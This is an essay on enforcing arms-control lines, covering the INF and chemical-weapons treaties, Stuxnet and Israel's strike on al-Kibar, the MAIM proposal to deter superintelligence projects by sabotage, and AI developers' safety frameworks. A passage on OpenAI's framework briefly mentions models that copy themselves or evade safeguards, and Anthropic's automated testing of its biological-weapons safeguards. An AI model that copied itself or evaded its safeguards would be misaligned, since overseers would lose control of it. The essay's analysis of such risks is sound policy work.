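The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspections continued until 2001, as the treaty specified.

American officials later concluded that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. They raised this with Russia in 2013 and published their finding in July 2014, but gave few details, partly to protect their intelligence sources. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Europe. By 2017 American officials said that Russia had deployed the missile. In December 2018 the United States, with NATO's support, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

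The response came five years after the finding and was largely what Iklé called restorative. The United States could again build the missiles it had given up, and it tested one 16 days later. Russia kept the missile it already had. The violation may not have been Trump's only reason for leaving, since he had also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

The United States had more success with an earlier violation. In 1983 its satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Reagan and Bush governments made its removal a condition for further agreements on strategic arms. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted those agreements, whereas by 2014 Russia and the United States had little left to offer each other in arms control.

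### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties, whereas the INF Treaty had two, either of which could respond on its own. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States was the last to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in July 2023. Members also restrict sales of certain chemicals to countries outside the convention. These restrictions apply without proof of a violation and give those countries a reason to join.

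Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. In 2018, after Russia blocked the renewal of a UN inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria, members voted to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) name those responsible. Its investigators have since attributed several attacks to the Syrian government.

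Members responded in 2021 by suspending Syria's voting rights in the organisation. Two years later they declined to re-elect Russia to the executive council, after accusations that Russian forces had used chemical agents in Ukraine. Such penalties do some damage to a government's standing, but the damage is small compared with what it may hope to gain in a war. For stronger action, members can recommend collective measures to one another or take the case to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

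A public attribution still has some value because individual governments can base their own sanctions on it. In terms of Iklé's problem, the OPCW has raised p, the probability of detection, but has done little to raise r, the probability of a response.

### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman argue that a state may refuse inspections even when it is complying with a treaty, because inspections that can prove its compliance may also show its rivals where and how to attack it. Governments that suspect a violation usually take such a refusal as a sign of guilt.

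In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other monitors it. An attempt to arm succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and everyone then sees the new weapon. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state notices it with probability τ. S is the most that the monitoring state can offer in return for compliance, and T is the expected gain from cheating after paying for the weapons. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal can deter cheating if

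[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ T

Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 10 and T is 4. If satellites and spies give a τ of 0.2, the left side is only 2.8, so the state cheats. Inspectors could raise τ, and any value above one third would deter cheating.

But opening its sites to inspectors also makes the state easier to attack. If the other side would prefer attacking to keeping the deal once τ passed 0.6, the two could agree on any level of inspection between one third and 0.6. If it would attack once τ passed 0.25, they could not agree on any level, because inspections that revealed enough to satisfy the other side would also lead it to attack.

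Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the service that guarded him. That service had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting plots to overthrow Saddam. In recordings that American forces later captured, he and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of weapons and invaded in 2003.

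Saddam also had little to gain by cooperating with inspectors. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq might therefore have resisted even inspectors who posed no danger to the regime.

Iran's position since June 2025 fits the model well. If Iran listed where its uranium is, the IAEA could check whether any is missing, but an attacker could also use the list to choose what to bomb. Iran would also refuse inspections if it were hiding a weapons programme, so its refusal is weak evidence either way. Inspecting AI training might pose a similar problem, because inspectors could learn a developer's methods while checking its compliance.

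Coe and Vaynman also conclude that rivals could always reach a deal if inspection carried no such danger. That holds only if the monitoring state is willing to respond to what it finds. The Security Council is often unwilling to respond, and better inspections would not have changed how Russia and China voted on Iran.

### Limits that held, and how states left them

The treaties with the best records mostly limited things that were large, slow to build and visible from outside. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit battleships, with no inspections. Britain's Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship. It accepted that its spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, since such excesses made little difference. Talks on freezing the superpowers' missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once each side could use satellites to count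 the other's silos.

A limit above zero is also easier to police than a total ban. Coe and Vaynman note that one or two hidden weapons matter much less when each state is allowed a hundred than when no state is allowed any.

Satellites could easily miss mobile missiles, so the INF Treaty relied on inspections, and negotiators had to limit what inspectors would learn. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty confined permanent monitoring to one plant on each side. At the Soviet plant, the Americans used a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union had also become more willing to accept inspections, because its political leaders decided that inspections would embarrass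 the army more than they endangered the country. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises Vaynman's later argument that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make such agreements possible.

Agreeing on the response in advance helped enforcement. Snapback worked as intended ten years after it was written, in a Security Council that would not have agreed on new sanctions. It was less useful against Iran's gradual advances because it offered only one very large penalty. American sanctions laws could also take effect without a new international agreement, though a president could avoid applying them, as in Pakistan's case. These laws were most effective when the target needed something from the United States.

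States that found it hard to cheat in secret could still leave a treaty openly. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would quit the naval treaty, which required two years' warning and so gave its rivals time to start building. The NPT requires only three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing, claiming that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

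## Covert action and secret signals, from nuclear programmes to AI sabotage

When diplomacy and inspections fail to stop a weapons programme, a government may attack it in secret. The attack can destroy equipment, but it seems a poor way to support a public threshold, because other states cannot learn from a secret punishment and voters cannot punish a leader for ignoring a threat they never heard about. If credibility depended only on these audiences, covert enforcement would add nothing to it.

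### Who sees a covert act

The political scientists Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2017 that the most important observer of a covert operation usually sees it. A government that secretly arms rebels may fool its own voters, but the army fighting those rebels will soon notice the new weapons and can usually work out who sent them. The sponsor also spends money it cannot recover, and it risks retaliation, as well as a scandal at home if the operation leaks. A rival therefore has reason to treat the operation as a costly signal, even though nobody announced it.

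The rival may even help keep the secret. Carson's 2018 book *Secret Wars* describes how Soviet pilots fought American aircraft during the Korean War in fighters with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but Washington said nothing. Carson argues that both governments feared an open admission would create public pressure for a wider war. Soviet secrecy and American silence showed each government that the other wanted to keep the war limited.

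In the inequality V + A > E, covert action lowers E, the downside of acting, because a target that can pretend nothing happened is less likely to retaliate. It also lowers A, the penalty for backing down, because a leader who made no public threat can back down without embarrassment. Covert enforcement is therefore easier both to carry out and to abandon, and the target has to judge the declarer mainly by its past actions.

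### Threats made in private

A government can also threaten in private, as Israel did in 1976 when it sent Syria a line on a map. In a 2007 article, "Efficient Secrecy", the political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki used a formal model to explain why this can work. Most earlier research on audience costs had focused on the leader who makes the threat. Kurizaki also considered the target's leader, who may look weak at home if he gives in to a public demand.

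Suppose a target would lose 4 by conceding in private, 7 by conceding in public, and 10 if it resisted and was punished. If it thinks a public threat is 60% likely to be genuine, it expects to lose 6 by resisting and 7 by conceding, so it resists. If the threat is private and the target thinks it is only 50% likely to be genuine, the target expects to lose 5 by resisting and 4 by conceding, so it concedes. In this invented example, the private threat is less credible but more effective. Kurizaki concluded that private threats can succeed, and that secrecy can help leaders avoid wars neither side wants.

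Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested how the White House read public and private Soviet threats during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. They digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents and used statistical text analysis to compare Soviet statements with White House assessments of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions affected those assessments more than statements of either kind. Private statements had a larger effect than public ones, which were noisier and made it harder to tell what Moscow meant.

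Khrushchev did not have to face voters, so under audience-cost theory American officials had less reason to take his public threats seriously than those of an elected leader. The result is therefore stronger evidence that private threats can work than that public ones are useless. It also comes from a single crisis between two governments that talked constantly. But if actions are generally more convincing than words, a covert attack that the target recognises could add more to a declarer's credibility than another speech.

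### Israel's strike on Syria's reactor

In 1981, after Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor, Prime Minister Menachem Begin publicly declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Early in 2007, Israel obtained evidence that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush preferred diplomacy, partly because American intelligence, though confident about the reactor, had little evidence of the rest of a weapons programme. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on the night of 5–6 September 2007.

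Israel did not officially admit this until March 2018. It kept quiet mainly so that Bashar al-Assad would not have to explain to Syrians what he had lost, which made it easier for him not to retaliate. The Syrian government said that Israeli aircraft had dropped munitions on empty land, and it then cleared the site. Israel and Syria kept the same secret, much as the Soviet Union and the United States had in Korea, and no war followed.

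The strike seems to have ended the project permanently, since Syria is not known to have built another reactor. Al-Kibar was an unusually good target because it was a single large building that had taken years to construct with foreign help and had not yet started operating. Assad learned that Israel could find a reactor he had hidden from inspectors, and that it would act even when the United States declined to.

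The attack therefore made Begin's declared line more believable to the target, although Israel did not claim responsibility for it. Other governments could draw the same conclusion after American officials published photographs of the reactor in April 2008. Some could also conclude that a programme spread over several buried sites would be safer than one in a single building above ground.

Neither Israel nor the United States had told the IAEA about Syria's reactor before the attack. By the time Syria admitted inspectors in June 2008, it had put up a new building on the site. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. Its board then referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

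### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. In 2012, the journalist David Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had built it together, though neither has officially confirmed this.

The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, probably because of the worm. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the whole sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Outside experts doubted this because Iran replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

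Stuxnet was designed to make Iranian engineers blame bad parts or their own mistakes, so at first Iran did not know it was being attacked. Sabotage that the victim mistakes for an accident does damage but sends no signal. This is an important limit on Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument, which holds only if the target recognises the operation as deliberate.

Once the worm became public, Iran learned that its enemies could reach a plant not connected to the internet. It may also have inferred that Washington preferred sabotage to bombing. It improved its defences and expanded its own cyber forces, which American officials later blamed for attacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

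Stuxnet slowed Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon, the line Obama had drawn, but it did not make Washington's promise to enforce that line more believable. Iran was still some way from having a weapon, and nobody told it what would make the sabotage stop. The operation may have had more effect on Israel. According to Sanger, American officials brought Israel into it partly to convince the Israelis that there was an alternative to an air strike.

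### Why governments keep proof to themselves

A government that discovers a violation by spying often cannot prove it without revealing how it found out. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. The United States faced it over Russia's banned missile. When a government withholds the details, other states have to take its accusation on trust.

Carnegie and Carson propose giving the intelligence to an international body that can check it and act on it without publishing it. They collected data on intelligence that states had given to the IAEA and found that states shared more after the agency became better at protecting secrets. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell. But states with good intelligence services can choose which violations to report, and they are unlikely to report their friends.

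Governments may also keep quiet about a violation for reasons other than protecting sources. American officials said they had waited seven months to talk about al-Kibar partly because publicity might have pushed Syria into retaliating. Carnegie and Carson argue in a 2018 article that publicising a violation can also weaken the rule, by showing states how often others break it. For example, three of ten states might secretly violate a ban that the other seven will obey as long as they know of no more than two violators. The seven comply while the cheating stays secret, but exposing all three violators gives them a reason to abandon the ban. Punishing the violators after exposing them could instead strengthen the rule, so exposure is most dangerous where enforcement is weak.

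A government that learned through espionage that a rival's AI project had crossed a line would face the same choice. If it published the proof, it might lose the source and could also show other developers that a dangerous technique works. If it kept the proof secret, it would have to rely on private threats or covert action, and third parties could not judge whether it was right.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

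Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States and China could restrain each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

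The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might be able to dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, everyone might be in danger. Its rivals would fear for their survival either way, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A government that expected this would have little reason to start such a project.

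Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because their projects are relatively easy to sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later argued that frontier developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. It added that most of these developers have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

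These facts show that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, but for deterrence to exist already, governments must also be holding back because they fear it.

The threatened response is an escalation ladder that starts with spying and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Starting with a mild step gives the target a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether that step is enough.

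Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to limit escalation. Rivals would discuss the ladder in advance, so that neither mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities and use inspections to distinguish those pursuing superintelligence from those merely running chatbots. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that only a missile could stop them. That would require each government to leave some of its most valuable technology exposed to its main rival.

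### A line that others can see

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, favours stopping the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) nevertheless concludes that MAIM as proposed would probably not be an effective or stable deterrent. It checks the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence:

1. The target cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the line.
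2. The declarer can monitor the line.
3. It can also communicate the line clearly.
4. The target believes that the declarer is able to act.
5. The target believes that it is willing to act.
6. The punishment outweighs what the target hopes to gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

The first three concern the line itself, which MIRI considers MAIM's main problem. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at "intelligence recursion", when thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that this is close to the last point at which anyone could react, since superintelligence might follow too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, known as salami tactics, because each new model speeds up AI research only a little more than the last.

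Drawing the line earlier creates other difficulties. An early line would have to cover much useful work, because a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. A foreign government would have to track these capabilities from outside.

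Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. If talks fail to make a line clear, Hendrycks and Khoja add, a mild act of sabotage can clarify it.

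Sabotage can signal a threshold only if the target recognises it as sabotage and knows what provoked it. Stuxnet met neither condition at first. Signalling this way also lets the declarer set the line after the event, so a target that wants to comply has little to go on. A destructive cyberattack is at least an event that both sides could recognise, whereas MAIM's vague threshold covers work that developers do every day.

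Governments may also misread what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American rivals. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

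False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 projects a government watches are dangerous, and its spies flag 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. They would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. The escalation ladder reduces the harm, since slowing a harmless project is a much smaller mistake than bombing it. But Arnold points out that a government that fears permanent domination may not want to wait for better information, and that its rival, knowing this, may want to strike first.

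Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a crossing it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect one. Espionage could reveal enough to support an initial threat, but it would also make an agreement harder to reach. Spies who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods as well, so each side has a strong reason to keep the other out.

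### Stopping a project or slowing it down

Sabotage may fail to stop a rival's AI development even when a government knows exactly what the rival is doing. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from an earlier copy after an attack. AI hardware is spread over many sites, and operators can switch machines off when they detect an attack. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

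Sabotage may delay a rival without changing who finishes first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States. If Chinese sabotage delayed American developers by four months, they would still finish two months ahead. If American sabotage then delayed China by four months, the gap would be six months again.

Delay could still matter a great deal at the right moment. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that a short lead could become a very large gap in capability once AI systems are doing the research. It adds that stealing a rival's model is arguably also sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

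Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, doubts that either country could do enough damage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja picture far fewer targets, all enormous data centres that attackers could find and disable. Whether sabotage would work therefore depends heavily on how concentrated frontier AI development is. That could change, because governments that feared sabotage would have a reason to disperse their computing power.

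Sabotage may also be too weak a punishment. Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and another RAND colleague objected that a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so racing leaves it no worse off. Iklé found the same weakness in restorative measures against treaty violators. To deter a determined government, an attacker would have to threaten something besides the project, and MIRI warns that such threats carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

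Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state racing to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it refused every demand for talks and inspections, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger action. They also think MAIM would be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence, because threats aimed at especially risky methods could push a rival towards safer ones. Steering rivals towards safer methods is a more modest aim than preventing every bid for dominance, but a more plausible one.

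Protecting AI projects more heavily also creates a danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers secured their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. An attacker would then have lost the less severe options, which were supposed to give both sides time to stop.

A government might also not dare to begin sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. This might deter Chinese leaders from sabotage if they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

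In a separate essay, Oscar Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put rough numbers on these doubts. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three steps and gives his own probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
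| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how quickly confidence falls even when each step seems more likely than not. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, because Delaney gives even an attack that worked well enough to matter a 40% chance of failing to make the United States yield.

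### What models and wargames add

Nobody has tested MAIM between real governments, so researchers have used game theory and role-playing exercises. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperating. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

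Suppose that each country gains 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. A country that sabotages alone gains 4, and its victim gains nothing. Each country gains 1 more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with 1 instead of 3. These numbers are invented, but Root also finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth, while mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

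Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to make sabotage unnecessary, but in Root's basic model both countries carry it out. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike made the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root included dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that do not do what their makers intended.

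People playing governments in tabletop exercises have behaved similarly. In the exercises described in MIRI's critique, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both projects, but the critique reports no game so far in which sabotage halted AI development, and it notes that the sample is limited. In another game, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying a transformative AI system. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time.

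Such games are better evidence of what people might try than of what would happen if they did. Designers decide how much damage sabotage does, and if the rules say an attack sets a team back one turn, sabotage will always cause delay. The players also risk nothing. But they often began sabotage without a clear line, which casts doubt on the idea that governments would need one before acting.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

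MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence in its basic reasoning. In both, each side can do the other serious harm, and each is supposed to show restraint because it expects a response. Vague threats can also help to deter in both, as they did over Berlin. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks most of them. Their main contrasts are these:

| What deterrence relies on | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
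|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | A nuclear attack | Gradual progress with no obvious stopping point |
| A visible trigger | States can see missiles coming | Developers may be able to hide their progress |
| A known culprit | Usually obvious | Hard to identify |
| A response that works | Almost certain devastation | Possibly only a delay |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that some of these comparisons are misplaced. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on disabling a project before it is complete. The attacker therefore needs no weapons that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage may deter a developer even if it could never identify the saboteur.

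Sabotage is less likely to lead to war if it is anonymous, and it can still discourage investment, much as frequent theft can discourage people from opening shops. But anonymity hinders an attacker that wants to bargain, because a developer that doesn't know who is attacking it also doesn't know whose demands it would have to meet. If Russia and China are both suspects, a concession to China may not end the attacks.

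Mazarr thinks MAIM is dangerous because it relies on prevention rather than retaliation. In his view, the Cold War was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has a reason to act quickly, because striking first may disable its rival's project and waiting may leave it facing a superintelligence able to block any attack.

He would therefore protect AI systems from attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend nearly the opposite. The disagreement is largely about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. If it came in many small, uneven steps, as Mazarr expects, no single moment would justify an attack, and resilience would be the safer choice. But a well-protected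 project would frighten everyone else if superintelligence came suddenly.

Nuclear weapons may also limit what superintelligence could achieve. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon, who developed the theory of tying hands, argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI can still protect itself from invasion, and has less reason to start a war over a data centre. Karl Mueller cautions in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might attack anyway.

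The attacks on nuclear programmes in Syria and Iran are closer precedents for MAIM, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development. Like al-Kibar, a frontier data centre is large, expensive and hard to hide. But a rich country can replace its chips, much as Iran could replace its centrifuges, and a developer can save a trained model even more easily by copying it to another site. The target's ability to retaliate matters even more. Syria could do little to Israel without suffering worse in return, whereas China and the United States could each retaliate with nuclear weapons.

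Both countries are also developing the technology they would be trying to stop. Under Israel's line, Syria had to give up a reactor, but if China sabotaged American AI while advancing its own, it would be asking the United States to fall behind. Delaney expects such sabotage to provoke escalation. He thinks a Chinese government worried enough to attack would probably also be willing to slow its own work in return for American restraint, which would give Washington a reason to comply. Each side would then need a way to check that the other had slowed down.

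## What AI developers' safety frameworks commit them to

AI developers publish their limits on AI, whereas rival governments would need spies or inspectors to learn each other's. Most of a frontier safety framework describes how the company intends to work. A smaller part consists of commitments, which are statements that an outsider could show the company had broken.

### The terms of three frameworks

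Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains one of the more detailed sets of limits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, each with a "High" and a "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is similar.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
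| Limit for biological weapons | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a catastrophic weapon | AI that gives novices meaningful help to make a known weapon | AI that helps people with low or moderate resources enough to cause severe extra harm |
| Who measures | Its own staff, with outside review of some risk reports | Its own staff, with some outside testing | Its own staff, with some outside testing |
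| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse a decision | Internal governance bodies |
| What must follow | Safeguards at least as strong as the present ones | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | An internally approved safety case before general release, and tighter security |
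| Who may change the text | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, advised by the same group | Google |
| If a rival moves first | No pledge to halt alone | May lower its safeguards if overall risk does not rise | May make its measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

All three companies measure their own models and judge the results themselves. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in it, chooses some of its directors and can ask for an outside review of a risk report. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy but doesn't need its approval.

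Anthropic must publish a new version of its safety policy by the day it takes effect, so people relying on the policy may learn of a change only when it already applies. States leaving an arms control treaty, by contrast, usually have to give notice, so their rivals have time to prepare.

Meta and xAI have less developed frameworks. In February 2025 Meta promised to halt development only if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so a model that only matched its rivals could pass. It has since published a fuller framework. In August 2025 xAI set numerical limits, such as requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous questions in its tests. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine developers, found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release. It also found it unclear which body at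 Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Some developers now keep a document for regulators that is separate from their safety framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it complies with Californian and European law, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A separate document makes compliance easier to follow, but a company's strictest promises may be in the safety framework, which regulators cannot enforce.

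### When a rival moves first

OpenAI used to say that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025, it changed this policy so that it can release a model that reaches the High level if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes this adjustment as optional. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer.

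The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a rival's unguarded model already answers nine of ten dangerous questions. If OpenAI's model then answered eight of the same nine, an attacker would learn almost nothing new, and OpenAI could argue that it had not increased the danger. A third developer could then make the same argument about its own model. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this "risk creep". The promise to announce the change would at least let outsiders see it happening, though.

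Fortune reports that some experts praised the revision for its clearer risk categories and greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, while others had concerns. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that safety will depend more and more on real-world safeguards as models become more capable.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not meet the new criteria for severe harm. The first framework had rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that many of the remedies lie with society at large but denied that this excused OpenAI.

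In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then OpenAI had concluded that a forthcoming model might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed some flexibility. If the company could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

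Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, dated 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral pledge. Anthropic now publishes one list of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others continued, the company argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic thinks this could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused.

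Anthropic also argues that it cannot yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a limit, or which safeguards would be enough, and that its earlier lists of controls were too rigid. It prefers to publish goals it expects to reach and to grade its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, records that it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards nearly three months early. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an employee in a personal capacity, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The policy's earlier text had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

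Critics think Anthropic gave up its most important commitment. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the company abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also complains that Anthropic wrote a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models it uses internally.

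The experts who graded developers for the Future of Life Institute described a "moving goalpost" across the industry. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and it urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. Anthropic concedes that no developer had yet paused while less careful rivals continued, which means it dropped its pledge because of a problem it expected but had not yet faced.

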